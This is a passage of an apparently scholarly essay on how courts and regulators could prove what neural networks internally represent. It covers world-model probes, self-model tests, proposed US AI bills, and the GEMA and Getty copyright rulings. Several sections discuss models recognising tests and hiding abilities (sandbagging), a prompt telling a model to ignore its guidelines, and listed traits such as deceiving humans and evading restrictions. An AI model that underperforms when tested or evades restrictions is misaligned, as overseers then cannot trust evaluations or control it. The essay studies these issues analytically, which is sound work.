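A network with limited memory therefore can't store a complete list of histories, but it won't necessarily have a coherent map either. It can also save space with shortcuts that usually work, as the taxi networks apparently did and Othello-GPT does with its local rules.

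### Why decoding and behaviour can disagree

In the taxi network trained on shortest routes, a probe identified the current intersection 91% of the time, yet the network's compression score was 0.10. Both results can be correct because the probe tested whether the activations carry information about the taxi's location, while the compression score tested whether the network permits the same routes from that location regardless of how the taxi arrived.

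A network may also fail to use information that a probe can find. Balogh and Jelasity trained probes to read the chessboard from the last layer of each network, then had White choose the moves that most increased the probe's error. If the networks relied on the decoded board, this should have caused many illegal moves, but it often caused fewer than random play did. In the networks trained on the largest sets of games, at least 80% of the illegal moves were also illegal on the decoded board, so the networks played them even though the probe had recovered enough information to rule them out.

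Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the decoded boards play little causal role in most of their networks, but their evidence is strongest for the last layer. A network could use the board in its middle layers to choose a move and leave an unused copy in the last one. Editing several layers, as in the Othello-GPT experiments, would test this more directly.

Richens and colleagues point out that a probe could also succeed where their own method fails, because an agent might have an accurate model but plan badly with it.

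### Which results matter in law

On the performance reading, ordinary behavioural results may be enough. The test in California's statute is whether a system *can* infer how to generate outputs. On this reading, a neural network that produces valid taxi routes at least 96% of the time plainly can, whatever its compression score. The statute does not require its outputs to form a coherent map. The performance-based exclusion in the EU guidelines calls for a comparison with a simple statistical rule, not a test of world models.

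On the internal-structure reading, behavioural tests can check the findings of probes and interventions. If an expert testified that a taxi network uses a map of Manhattan, and the network failed after a few detours, that would be a good reason to doubt her. The failure would not refute a narrower claim that the network tracks the taxi's position on ordinary routes. The theorems help least on this reading, because it is supposed to distinguish a planner from a huge lookup table, and the theorems apply equally to both.

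If a legal test is read as referring to the process by which a system was built, neither the behavioural results nor the theorems matter much. All the taxi and chess networks learned from data, including the ones that failed every demanding test.

A court would also have to decide whether to test the trained model or the whole system. Suppose a company added a hand-written program to one of the chess networks to block illegal moves. The product would survive every attack by Balogh and Jelasity's opponent, although the network itself would be no better. The company could fairly claim credit for the improvement on the performance reading. On the internal-structure reading, the product would now certainly contain a model of the board, because the blocking program would need to keep one, which an engineer could point to in the source code.

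## Proposed tests for a system's model of itself

A self-model is a system's internal model of itself. It is harder to check than a network's record of an Othello board, which anyone can compare with the actual board, because people disagree about what the system is. Brad Sherman, a Democratic congressman from California, has drafted a legal test that refers to a self-model. His *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) would extend a defined term to any "artificial intelligence process that may possess" at least one of four kinds of property.

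One clause of Sherman's proposal covers "one or more indicator properties of self awareness". Its two examples are "the capacity to maintain and use an internal model of itself over time" and "self referencing consciousness". The other three clauses concern threats to government or human control, "ambition", and self-preservation. The four are joined by "or", so a system that met the self-awareness clause would not have to meet any other.

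The amendment identifies the term it would extend only by page and line number, so its wording alone doesn't determine what duties or prohibitions would follow. The print was probably the House's version of the annual defence policy bill, because Sherman's second amendment to it would add a section to Title XV, numbered in the 1500s. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) discusses five AI provisions of the previous year's defence act in detail, and four have section numbers in that range. The second amendment would state Congress's opinion that the government and AI companies should research how to control systems' ability to develop self-awareness, but it doesn't define "self-awareness" either. House members submit such amendments to the Rules Committee, which chooses which ones reach a vote, so they have no legal force at this stage.

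### From indicator to criterion

The phrase "indicator properties" probably comes from research on consciousness, though Sherman cites no source. In 2023, Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues published a report listing 14 indicator properties, drawn from scientific theories of consciousness, that researchers could check AI systems for. The list does not include a general model of oneself over time. The closest entry is a model of the system's own attention that helps it control what it attends to.

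Butlin, Long and colleagues treat each indicator as evidence that a system is conscious, and systems with more indicators as stronger candidates. Under Sherman's amendment, one indicator is enough. Doctors treat fever as a sign of flu but also look for other signs. A law that defined flu patients as people with "one or more" signs would cover everyone with a fever.

The word "including" also means the two examples are not a complete list, so a regulator could argue for other indicators of self-awareness. The amendment does not specify who decides which indicators count.

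### What each part would require

A robot vacuum does much of what the clause describes. It records its battery charge and its position on the floor plan, updates both as it cleans, and returns to the charger when its charge is low. On a literal reading of the clause, that is a capacity to maintain and use an internal model of itself over time. A court might avoid this result by reading the example in light of the words before it and counting a self-model only if it indicates self-awareness. But the court would then need another test for self-awareness, and the example had seemed to be that test.

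| Words in the clause | What an examiner would have to show |
|---|---|
| "internal model" | A state inside the system corresponds to something and could be wrong about it |
| "of itself" | The state is about this system, not about AI systems in general or a fictional character |
| "maintain", "over time" | The state lasts, and changes when the system changes |
| "use" | Changing the state changes the system's behaviour as predicted |
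| "capacity" | The system can do all this under some conditions, even if it seldom does |
| "may possess" | Either that the system has the property, or only that nobody has ruled it out |

For a language model, "itself" could mean the trained model, the product built around it, or the assistant character in whose voice it writes. A model may also have learned facts about itself from news articles, just as it learned facts about Texas, without recognising that they apply to it. The philosopher John Perry illustrated this gap with a shopper who leaves a trail of sugar from a torn sack. The shopper can know that whoever has the torn sack is making a mess without realising "I am making a mess". An examiner could look for the equivalent of that realisation by changing the system, such as by disabling its web search without announcing it, and checking whether its internal state and plans change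 to match.

A language model's weights stay the same while people use it, so a self-model that changes over time would have to be stored elsewhere. It could be in the activations that the system reuses from earlier text in a conversation, or in a file where some products let the model keep notes between conversations. Notes about what the system has done and which tools it can use would be the easiest self-model to prove, because anyone could read them. The company might reply that a file outside the network is not "internal". Whether it is would depend on whether the law applies to the trained model or to the whole product.

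The phrase "may possess" has the largest effect on the burden of proof. If it is loose drafting for "possesses", a regulator would need positive evidence of a self-model. If it expresses uncertainty, the regulator would only have to show that the system might have one. Failed probes and edits can't rule out a self-model in a large network, so under that reading almost every large language model would meet the clause, and interpretability would matter mainly to companies trying to show that their systems fall outside it.

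### Where a model's self-descriptions come from

The easiest way to look for a self-model is to ask the system about itself, but its answer may only repeat training text. Šekrst (2026) investigated this in *Who Put the I in AI?*, using Pythia and OLMo 2, two families of small language models whose developers released copies saved during training. She gave these copies a fixed set of 40 items and counted stock phrases in the training text, or in a close substitute for it.

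Developers first train such models on a huge, largely uncurated body of text, then fine-tune them on a much smaller set of example dialogues, and finally adjust them towards answers that graders prefer. The table gives Šekrst's counts per billion tokens (word-sized pieces of text).

| Phrase | The Pile (general text) | Dolma (later general text) | Example dialogues | Preferred and rejected answers |
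|---|---|---|---|---|
| "as an AI language model" | 0 | 0.28 | 2,664 | 4,907 |
| "I don't have feelings" | 2.4 | 2.9 | 175 | 203 |
| "I don't have time" | 226 | 366 | 106 | 165 |

The models' behaviour changed at the same stage as their training text. Šekrst measured how likely OLMo 2 was to continue "As an AI language model, I don't have" with "feelings". The probability was 0.0013 after four trillion tokens of general text, and 0.246 after a further 0.65 billion or so tokens of example dialogues. She had predicted that the model would learn the denial from general text, because Dolma contains chatbot transcripts, but the probability stayed low until fine-tuning.

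The finished model's answers also depended heavily on the prompt. It denied being conscious in 23 of 25 answers to a plain question. When Šekrst told it to ignore its guidelines and answer plainly, it claimed to be conscious in 19 of 25 answers. When asked to write a diary entry as itself, it described a human day in 24 of 25 attempts, with details such as jogging through a park.

Consciousness is a poor subject for testing a self-model, because a system could keep an accurate record of its tools and memory without having a settled answer to a question that philosophers haven't settled. The diary entries are more relevant, because a system that consulted a model of itself would not be expected to write that it went jogging. However, a system that wrote this might have taken the request as an invitation to write fiction.

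Šekrst also removed the formatting that marks whose turn it is to speak, and the share of the finished model's responses in which it referred to itself as an AI fell from 33.8% to 5.2%. Much of its self-description therefore depended on a cue that it was writing as an assistant. But her models had between 410 million and 1.4 billion parameters, and she does not claim that her data settle the question for much larger commercial models.

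### A causal condition

A sentence that comes from training text can still be true. People also learn from others how to talk about pain. Šekrst argues that their reports still count as evidence because other findings show that they depend on the person's state. For example, reports of a sensation vary with the strength of the stimulus, and brain damage can separate the report from the state.

Under her "Causation Condition", a report is testimony for a state only if that state helps produce the report. She compares a person who mentions that it is raining with a recording of the same sentence. The recording is no evidence about today's weather, because it would play the same words in sunshine. For an AI system, the corresponding question is whether the report would have been different if the state had been different and the prompt the same.

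Preference training does not establish a connection between a model's self-descriptions and its internals, because graders choose between pieces of text and can't check them against what is inside the model. The training would therefore reward a false denial just as it would a true one.

Šekrst requires an intervention to test self-descriptions that fine-tuning has made the default. Researchers must identify an internal state by something other than its tendency to produce the report, then change that state while keeping the prompt fixed. If the report changes, it depends on the state. The report must also stay the same when only the framing of the question changes, and "I" must refer to the system.

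The requirement to identify the state independently excludes some experiments. Šekrst discusses one in which Kim and colleagues computed the difference between a model's activations when it claimed to be conscious and when it denied it. Adding that difference to the model's activations changed what it claimed. But the researchers had derived the difference from the claims themselves, so the result shows only that the model's claims depend on whatever produces them.

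The condition applies equally to denials, so a company could not show that its product falls outside Sherman's clause by quoting the product's statement that it has no self-model. A regulator likewise could not rely on a statement that it has one. Part of the standard is arguably too strict, since a system with a good self-model might still play along with a fictional prompt. Šekrst relies most on a fairer comparison, in which both prompts ask the model directly but one first tells it that it has no inner life. With that addition, the finished model's denials rose from 58.8% to 92.0%.

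The condition also applies only to reports, which Sherman's clause does not mention. The vacuum tracks its battery without describing itself. An examiner could therefore use probes and interventions to prove that a system has a self-model, even if all its statements about itself come from its training text.

### Reports of injected concepts

In 2025, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic ran an experiment that comes closer to meeting the condition. He measured how a model's activations on prompts about one word differed from its activations on prompts about other words. He then told the model that he might inject a thought, added that difference to its activations, and asked whether it noticed anything and what the thought was about. Because the difference came from prompts about the word, it did not depend on anything the model had said about itself.

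According to Šekrst, the reports matched the injected concept about 20% of the time in models from Anthropic's Opus series, under favourable conditions and with almost no false positives. She accepts this as a real but unreliable case of a report that depends on an independently identified state. She also cites a 2026 paper by Gurnee and colleagues, who swapped one concept for another, as an example of the right way to identify the state.

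A 20% success rate makes a positive report much more informative than a negative one. Suppose an examiner injects a concept in half of all trials, and a model detects 20% of the injections with no false alarms. If the model reports an injection, there was one. If it reports nothing, the probability of an injection falls only from 50% to 44%, since (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5) ≈ 0.44. A negative report would therefore be almost useless to a company trying to prove that its product lacked the capacity.

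These results support the idea that a model can detect something about its own current activations. They are weaker evidence of a lasting self-model, because the model could detect an unusual pattern without keeping any general record of itself. A computer can likewise detect that it is overheating without such a record.

Another of Lindsey's experiments bears more closely on the phrase "over time". He inserted an out-of-place word into a model's answer and then asked whether the model had meant to write it. The model usually answered that the word was an accident. When he also injected the word's concept into the activations from before the word appeared, the model more often said it had intended the word. It seems to have used earlier activations to judge whether it had meant the word, at least within a single conversation. But it claimed an intention that Lindsey had given it, so even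 a report with the right kind of cause can mislead.

### Descriptions of habits and recognition of tests

Other experiments avoid the copying objection by training a model to behave in a new way. In 2025, Jan Betley, Xuchan Bao and colleagues trained a model to choose risky options in multiple-choice questions, using training data that never described the model as a risk-taker. The model then described itself as risk-seeking. Another model, trained to write insecure code, described its code as insecure.

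Neither model could have copied these descriptions from the examples that taught it the habit. But the training might have changed each model's choices and its self-description separately. The description would then be accurate without depending on the state behind the choices. To meet Šekrst's condition, researchers would have to find that state, change it, and check whether the description changed.

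In 2024, Felix Binder and colleagues tested whether a model knows anything about itself that an observer could not learn equally well. They trained one model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations, and a second model to predict the first from records of the first model's behaviour. The first model predicted its own behaviour better than the second did, which suggests that it used information the second lacked. This is the most direct evidence here on whether a system's model is of itself, but the researchers could not get the same result on more complex tasks.

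A model that recognises that it is being tested might also seem self-aware. In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues asked language models to judge whether transcripts came from tests or real use. The best model had an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people and 0.5 for guessing. The same year, Jord Nguyen and colleagues found that linear probes on a Llama model's activations could distinguish test prompts from realistic ones.

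If a probe of a network's internal state can distinguish test transcripts from ordinary ones, that is weak evidence of a self-model. Test questions often have an artificial style, which a network could detect in the same way that it detects that a text is a poem. Recognising a transcript as a test is also different from thinking "I am being tested", just as a shopper can know that someone's sack is torn without knowing that it is their own. To prove "use", researchers would have to change the state that the probe reads and check whether the model then acts as it does when nobody is testing it. Even that could show only that the network uses a model of its situation, rather than of itself.

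### A ban based on capabilities

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, S. 5493, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, depends mostly on what a system can do. Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The first part of this definition also covers systems that people could easily modify to reach that level. Stan (2026) reports in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that the bill would separately pause work on systems trained with at least 10^25 operations. That threshold is a tenth of California's, and a regulator could use training records to check whether a system meets it.

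The bill would also ban systems with "precursor" characteristics. In the libertarian magazine Reason, Del Schlangen explains that the bill defines these as any characteristics that "could lead to" superintelligence and lists six. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that displays even one. The list includes the ability to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research, and to get around restrictions and hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds a system's ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive humans, and modify its own functions.

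Most of these capabilities are easier to prove than a self-model. Examiners can test for hacking by giving a system an isolated copy of a computer network and seeing whether it breaks in. They don't need a theory of representation, and the other side can repeat the test. They can test whether a system is able to modify its own functions by checking whether the product has permission to change its own code or settings. The answer may differ between two products that contain the same trained model.

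The capacity to accelerate AI research is a matter of degree. Schlangen cites an estimate by the evaluation group METR that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as in an earlier period, mostly because of AI's use in research. The two sides could disagree about whether that counts as "greatly" accelerated, but they would be arguing about the same measurement. He points out that "automate" needs no such threshold and that the bill's sponsors have said today's models can automate research, so he concludes that the bill would outlaw existing systems. That is a serious objection to the bill's scope, but if he is right, this part of the test would also be easy to prove.

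Deception is the least purely behavioural item. A false answer may be an honest mistake, so proving that a system deceived someone requires evidence that it had the correct information and that this information influenced the false answer. Probes and interventions could help establish both. The capacity to deceive is much easier to show, because examiners could ask a system to bluff in a card game. A court that accepted this as proof would probably find the capacity in almost every capable chatbot.

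Behavioural tests are less reliable when a system fails them. The examiners may not have found the right prompt, or the system may have recognised the test and performed below its ability. The experiments on test recognition are useful here whether or not they reveal a self-model. If researchers could suppress the state that distinguishes tests from real use, and a system then showed a dangerous ability it had hidden, interpretability would have improved a capability test.

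Under both proposals, it is easier to prove that a system has the relevant property than to prove that it lacks it. S. 5493 bans systems that *display* a listed trait, so a regulator would have to show that a system displays one. Sherman's phrase "may possess" could instead require a company to prove that its product has no self-model. The bill is vaguer where it relies on what "could lead to" superintelligence or what people could "easily" modify, because testing the existing system can't settle either question.

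Sherman's amendment also lists capabilities, including hacking and the ability to threaten the continuity of government. A regulator with good evidence that a system can hack would have little reason to try to prove that the system has a model of itself, which is harder.

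## How courts find facts about the inside of a system

A regulator that takes a company to court under one of these laws must persuade the court that a word such as "model" has a certain meaning, which is a question of law. It must also prove that the company's system fits that meaning, which is a question of fact. Courts have different procedures for the two questions, and often different people decide them.

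### Law and fact

In a US federal trial, the judge decides what the statute means. A jury finds the facts, or the judge does if there is no jury. Appeal courts reconsider legal questions from scratch but rarely overturn findings of fact. An appeal court would therefore look afresh at how the judge defined "model", but usually not at whether the jurors should have believed one side's expert. Since the Supreme Court's *Loper Bright* decision in 2024, judges no longer have to accept a federal agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, although they still generally respect its findings of fact.

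In the EU, national courts and regulators find the facts. A national court that is unsure what the AI Act means can ask the Court of Justice, which interprets the law and sends the case back. The Court of Justice could say what "infers" means, but the national court would still have to decide whether a particular lender's scorecard infers in that sense.

An expert witness can easily blur the two questions. If she testifies that a network "contains a world model", she is choosing a definition as well as reporting an experiment. US patent trials separate the two steps: the judge first interprets the disputed words of the patent, often at a separate hearing, and the jury then decides whether the product matches them. A judge applying a statutory test could likewise rule at the start on whether, for example, an internal model must share its target's structure and affect what the system does,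 so that the experts know what to test.

### Two references from Bulgaria

There appears to be no published ruling yet on whether a disputed product meets any of the definitions of AI discussed here. Two Bulgarian cases at the Court of Justice come closest.

The first case began when a telecoms company sued a customer over unpaid phone bills, and the customer replied that the company's automatic calculation of fees fell under Article 86(1) of the AI Act (Inside Global Tech, *CJEU receives questions on the AI Act relating to automated decision-making*, 2025). That article gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions that rely on high-risk AI systems. In November 2024 the Sofia court sent the Court of Justice 17 questions (EUR-Lex, *Case C-806/24, YETTEL BULGARIA*, 2025).

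None of the 17 questions concerns the definition of an AI system. Several mention artificial intelligence and automated decisions together without distinguishing them. But a program that multiplies minutes by a tariff follows rules that people wrote, and Recital 12 excludes such programs from the Act. If the Court of Justice addresses the definition, it could dispose of much of the case on that ground.

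The fourth question, which matters more for evidence, is whether a court may demand "the black box data, the source code and the algorithm" from the company. Relying on Article 86 for this power is circular, because the article applies only to AI systems and a judge might need to see the code to find out whether the billing program is one.

In the other case, C-245/25, an expert witness used software to prepare a report for a court. According to MLex's *Bulgarian questions on ‘high-risk AI’ reach top EU court* (2026), the software simulates a road accident from data the expert enters. The question, as quoted by EU Law Radar, a site that follows EU litigation, is whether "high-risk AI system" covers a program that generates automated outcomes or "uses elements of artificial intelligence" and helps an expert write a report the judge will rely on. If the simulator just runs the equations of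 mechanics, it resembles the weather forecast Mitchell complained about, and the case would give the Court a good opportunity to say what "infers" excludes. The Court could also avoid the issue by ruling only on the list of high-risk uses.

### Song lyrics in a language model

Courts have already had to decide in copyright disputes what a trained model contains. GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for songwriters and publishers, sued two OpenAI companies over the lyrics of nine songs. The regional court in Munich ruled mostly in GEMA's favour on 11 November 2025, in a judgment published as LG München I's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025).

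German law treats any physical fixation of a work as a reproduction if it can let people perceive the work, directly or with technical help. The legal question was whether a trained model that has memorised a lyric contains a reproduction of it, and the factual question was whether OpenAI's models 4 and 4o had memorised the nine lyrics at issue.

Both sides agreed that the lyrics were in the training data. GEMA's lawyers had asked the chatbot simple questions, such as what a named song's lyrics were and how its chorus went. For some questions, they used custom assistants with web search turned off. The answers contained recognisable lyrics, usually with changes, and the lawyers submitted screenshots alongside the original lyrics.

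OpenAI argued that nobody could infer the contents of a model from its outputs. It said that the parameters reflect patterns learned from the whole body of training text, and that no identifiable set of data in them embodies a lyric. It also accused GEMA of provoking the answers by trying prompts repeatedly and by telling the custom assistants that they were experts on lyrics.

To show that a user can get a chatbot to produce almost anything, OpenAI submitted a puzzle of 13 small tasks whose answers together formed lines from two of the songs. One task produced the word "neuer" ("new") by asking for the surname of Manuel, the goalkeeper who won the 2014 World Cup with Germany. The judges thought the puzzle helped GEMA, because it had led the chatbot to each word, while GEMA's questions had supplied little more than a title.

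The court was convinced that the models had memorised the lyrics, and ruled out coincidence because the texts were too long and complex. As a rough illustration, if a program that had never seen a song could guess each next word correctly half the time, its chance of getting 50 words in a row would be 1 in 2⁵⁰, or about one in a quadrillion.

The judges held that it was legally enough for the lyrics to be in the model in a form from which people could reproduce them, and that GEMA did not have to point to a separate record of each lyric. The judges compared the model to a type of JPEG file in which the information about a picture is scattered, and to an MP3, which counts as a copy of a song even though compression discards much of the sound. They expressly left open how memorisation works.

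The court therefore based its finding on outputs, undisputed facts about training, and published research about memorisation, not on any examination of weights or activations. For cases where the training data are unknown, the judgment mentions another method, which is to look at the probabilities a model assigns to each next word. A model usually assigns much higher probabilities to text it has memorised.

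German scholars disagree about the result. In slides from April, Förster (2026) quotes Hofmann, who finds the reasoning convincing at its core, and Peukert, who objects that a model's parameters do not represent any particular work. In a copyright blog post, *Lost in (incidental) memorization*, Wyczik argues that the court mistook a side effect of training for copying. Peukert's objection resembles the dispute over what makes an internal state a representation. The judges avoided that dispute by asking only what people could get out of the model.

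OpenAI's appeal was still pending on 31 July 2026, according to *KI-Urteil* (2026), a report on the music site laut.de. That day the same court ruled largely for GEMA in a second case, against the music generator Suno, though this judgment was not final either. Whether the AI stores songs was again a central question, according to Tageblatt's *Gericht stärkt Urheberrechte gegen KI-Musikfirma Suno* (2026). The order published by LG München I (2026) also forbids Suno from reproducing the songs in the United States to train a music model.

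### Photographs and an image generator

A week before the first Munich judgment, the High Court in London appeared to reach the opposite conclusion. Getty Images, a photo agency, had sued Stability AI, the maker of the image generator Stable Diffusion.

Getty had dropped much of its case by the time of the judgment. It accepted that there was no evidence of training in the United Kingdom (Hogan Lovells, *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd (High Court)*). It also dropped its copyright claim about outputs after Stability blocked the prompts that produced them (SCL, *High Court issues eagerly-awaited judgment in Getty v Stability AI case*). The main remaining copyright question was whether the model itself was an "infringing copy" that Stability had brought into the country.

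Getty argued that making the weights would have infringed its copyright if Stability had done so in Britain, and that the finished weights were therefore an infringing copy. The judge accepted that an intangible thing such as a model could count as an "article" under the statute, but rejected the rest of the argument. In a passage quoted by the law firm Wiggin (2025), she wrote that the finished model "does not store any of those Copyright Works". Exposure to the photographs had altered the weights, but in her view the weights were only the product of patterns learned in training.

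Adde (2026), in *Getty Images v Stability AI*, describes the judge's conclusion about the model's weights as a finding on the evidence. But William Fry's *Getty Images v Stability AI* points out that Getty never claimed that the model stored its photographs, so the judge did not have to choose between rival accounts of what the weights contained. Her finding is therefore weaker evidence about image generators in general than it might seem. Hogan Lovells lists an appeal as pending.

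Both rulings can be right about the facts. They concern different models and different works, and a model may memorise a lyric that appears on hundreds of websites without memorising a photograph that appeared once in its training data. GEMA itself put the memorised share of training data at 1% or more. The evidence also differed. The Munich judges had screenshots of lyrics, while Getty had dropped its claim about outputs.

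### From outputs to contents

The Munich reasoning would help a regulator answer one argument a company might make, that its network has no internal world model because nobody can point to the component that contains it. If a lyric can be in a model while scattered across its parameters, a record of the board or the road presumably can be too.

The method of proof transfers less well, because competent behaviour has several plausible explanations, whereas a long lyric in the output has only one if the lyric was in the training data and web search was off. A taxi network that produces valid routes might contain a map, a set of shortcuts or something closer to a lookup table. Such differences need not matter in copyright law, because a lookup table full of lyrics would also be a copy. On the internal-structure reading, the dispute is about these differences, so a court that inferred a model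 from good behaviour without determining the mechanism would in effect have adopted the performance reading.

### Expert evidence about probes and edits

A US court would normally hear about probes and interventions from an expert witness. Stanford Law School's *Neuroimaging Evidence in Criminal Cases* summarises Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence as requiring that the testimony help the jury, rest on sufficient facts and use sound methods that the expert has applied properly to the case. The judge checks this before the jury hears the testimony. If the judge has adopted the performance reading, they may exclude testimony about activations straight away because it doesn't help to answer the question.

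In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court listed considerations for judging whether a method is reliable. *Reliability and Admissibility of AI-Generated Forensic Evidence in Criminal Trials* (Singh and Devi, 2026) gives five: whether others can test the method, its error rate, standards for its use, peer review, and acceptance among scientists. Judges weigh these together, so they can admit evidence from a method that is weak on one of them.

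Interpretability evidence is strongest on testability. Probes and interventions both yield predictions that can fail, and the other side can repeat the experiments and their controls if it has access to the same network.

The error rate is a much bigger problem. A probe that reads the position of the car ahead correctly 95% of the time has a 5% error rate about the car, but a judge needs to know how often experts using the method wrongly conclude that a network relies on a fact, and how often they miss a fact it does rely on. Measuring this requires networks whose workings are already known, as in Lindsey's introspection experiment, where he injected the concepts himself. Untrained networks provide a partial check, which very flexible alignment maps fail. For states that a large commercial model has learned by itself, there are no known correct answers to check the experts' conclusions against.

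Researchers also have no agreed standards for choosing the layer, the type of probe, the pass mark or controls such as selectivity. A court could have both sides' experts agree on a protocol in advance.

Researchers have published many studies of probes and interventions, but a judge should ask who did the work. Singh and Devi note that trade secrets can limit outside review of commercial systems. Anthropic did the most detailed study of circuits in a commercial language model, using a model it had made. Peer review of a technique also doesn't establish that an expert used it properly on the product in dispute.

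Acceptance depends on how much the expert claims. Few researchers would deny that a well-controlled probe shows that activations carry information, but many would dispute that the same result shows an internal world model. Several incompatible explanations of one network can pass every experimental test. The difference between these claims could decide what the jury hears in some states, which still apply the older *Frye* standard, under which general acceptance is the main requirement. Singh and Devi add that popularity is not the same as scientific acceptance, a fair warning about a technique as widely used as probing.

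An expert would therefore do better to describe a specific experiment that others can repeat, such as "When I changed the network's record of this disc, its predicted moves changed to fit the altered board." An expert who says instead that "the network understands the board" risks having the testimony excluded.

Proposed Rule 707 would cover machine-generated evidence that a party submits without a human expert. Such evidence would have to meet a reliability standard equivalent to *Daubert*'s, according to *Network Intrusion Forensic Detection System with Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Vela and Pellicer, 2026). The rule would apply if a company submitted only a report from an automated tool that explains neurons, but an expert who testifies about her own probes would still come under Rule 702. Rule 707 is not in force. A committee approved the proposal on 10 June 2025, but a federal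 rule of evidence also needs the Supreme Court's approval, after which Congress has time to block it.

### A precedent from brain scans

Courts have considered evidence from another technology meant to reveal internal states. In *United States v. Semrau* (2012), a doctor accused of healthcare fraud offered the results of a functional MRI scan, which tracks changes in blood flow and oxygen in the brain. The scan supposedly showed that he was "generally truthful" when he said he had tried to follow the billing rules. The federal appeals court kept the evidence out.

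One reason was the method's error rate. Stanford Law School reports that the expert witness had acknowledged "a huge false positive problem", in which the method labelled 60% to 70% of truthful people as liars. Suppose it labels 65% of truthful people and 95% of liars as lying, and half of the people tested are lying. A "lying" result then raises the probability of a lie only from 50% to 59%, since 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.65) ≈ 0.59. A "truthful" result is more informative, because it would raise the probability of honesty from 50% to about 88%. The court excluded the doctor's result even though it was "truthful".

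Laboratory figures may not hold in real cases either. In a 2009 study of the technique, volunteers lied about stealing and damaging CDs in a pretend crime, and had much less to lose than a doctor on trial. A probe validated on tidy sentences written for an experiment has the same weakness when an expert applies it to a product in everyday use.

Interpretability has an advantage over brain scanning, though. An fMRI signal averages the activity of millions of cells, while a researcher can record every activation in a network exactly, change one and run the network again. The remaining uncertainty is mostly about how to interpret the measurements.

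Brains and networks also differ in whether an examiner can recover a past state. In *Commonwealth v. Chism* (2025), the highest court in Massachusetts considered brain scans of a defendant who was 14 at the time of his crimes. It relied on a consensus report that criticised using later scans to show someone's state of mind during an earlier act. The scans were also compared with a group of the wrong age. If a company has kept a network's exact weights, the input and any random settings, an examiner can recompute the activations behind a decision made a year ago. If the company has replaced the model and deleted its logs, she faces much the same problem as the experts in *Chism*.

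### Getting access

All of this requires the examiner to have the network. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (Cen, Ismael and Zheng, 2026) studies how parties in lawsuits try to get evidence about AI and other automated systems, and how the other side resists.

Cen and colleagues' largest set of cases concerns TrueAllele, a program that estimates how strongly a DNA sample points to a suspect. Defendants have often asked for its source code. The researchers found 24 proceedings in which the parties disputed disclosure of the code, and courts refused to order it in 21.

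In *Chubbs*, a 2015 California case, the court reasoned that the defence already understood the method from patents and published articles. But a published method can usually be programmed in many ways, and the choice between them may matter. The defence in *Pickett*, a 2021 New Jersey case, could show this with FST, a similar DNA program whose code had become available only because a court in an earlier case ordered its release. An audit had found that FST had an undocumented step that left out some weakly informative parts of the DNA, which could make a suspect look more likely to be guilty. The New Jersey court ordered access to TrueAllele and observed that the program's developer had written six of the seven peer-reviewed studies in its favour.

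Cen and colleagues describe the usual situation as a Catch-22, in which a party has to explain why it needs access but often can't do so without the information it is asking for. They call the result the "privatization of proof", because private companies control the evidence that others need to challenge them.

The figure of 21 out of 24 does not predict how a regulator would fare, because most regulators have investigative powers that defendants lack. The developer would also normally be a party to a case about a statutory test, and courts give developers less protection when they are parties. Still, the TrueAllele cases show that judges readily accept a general description of a system in place of the system itself. On the internal-structure reading, that would be a serious mistake for a neural network, since two networks with the same architecture and similar training can work differently.

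Source code would not be enough either, because an examiner can learn little from it about what the network has learned. The examiner needs the weights and a way to record and edit activations. Cen and colleagues identify seven things that one side tends to have without the other: models, data, documentation, logs, expertise, computing power and infrastructure. For example, a small agency that received the weights of a frontier model might have no machine able to run it.

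They argue that one kind of access can often replace another. A party without the weights might learn as much from user logs and a large number of queries. This works well on the performance reading, but less well when the law depends on internal structure. In that case, it is better for the examiner to choose the experiments and the company to run them on its own computers under supervision. Trade secrets need not prevent this, because a court can order secrecy, as the Munich court did twice during the GEMA case.

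Cen and colleagues propose a three-part test for disputes over access. It draws on proportionality and reasonable alternatives, and uses the legal claim as a baseline. By that logic, access to a system's internal states should be easier to get when the claim depends on them.

The examiner also needs access to the model before it becomes unavailable. OpenAI withdrew model 4 from its German chatbot service on 30 April 2025, five months before the hearing in the GEMA case. Screenshots still proved what the model had output, but running a probe requires the model itself. In a dispute about internal structure, a judge should order the company to keep a copy of the weights as soon as the case begins.

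### Who loses when nobody knows

A court can't postpone judgment until the science improves. If the evidence is inconclusive, the side with the burden of proof loses. How sure the court must be depends on the kind of case. In most US civil cases, a fact only has to be more likely than not, while in a criminal case the prosecution must prove it beyond reasonable doubt. German civil judges must be convinced that a fact is true, which is usually a higher standard than the US civil one.

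Suppose a judge uses evidence from probes and edits to estimate the probability that a driving network contains an internal world model. The table shows whether the law would apply to the network under three arrangements.

| Judge's estimate | Regulator must show a model is more likely than not | Prosecutor must prove a model beyond reasonable doubt | Company must show that no model is more likely than not |
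|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | No | No | No |
| 50% | No | No | Yes |
| 60% | Yes | No | Yes |

The evidence is the same in each row, but at 60% the law applies in a civil case and not in a criminal one. The bill by Sanders and Casar would send violators to prison, so prosecutors would have to meet the highest standard of proof for every disputed trait. A company that had to prove it has no model would be in the worst position.

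Judges can also ease one side's burden when the other holds all the information. GEMA argued that the processes took place entirely within OpenAI's sphere. It wanted the court to presume storage because the lyrics had been used in training and had reappeared in the output. OpenAI denied that experience supported that presumption and said it had already explained in detail how its models work. The judges did not need the presumption because the comparison of texts had convinced them. In a closer case, a court could require the company to explain what its network does, and draw conclusions if the explanation lacked detail.

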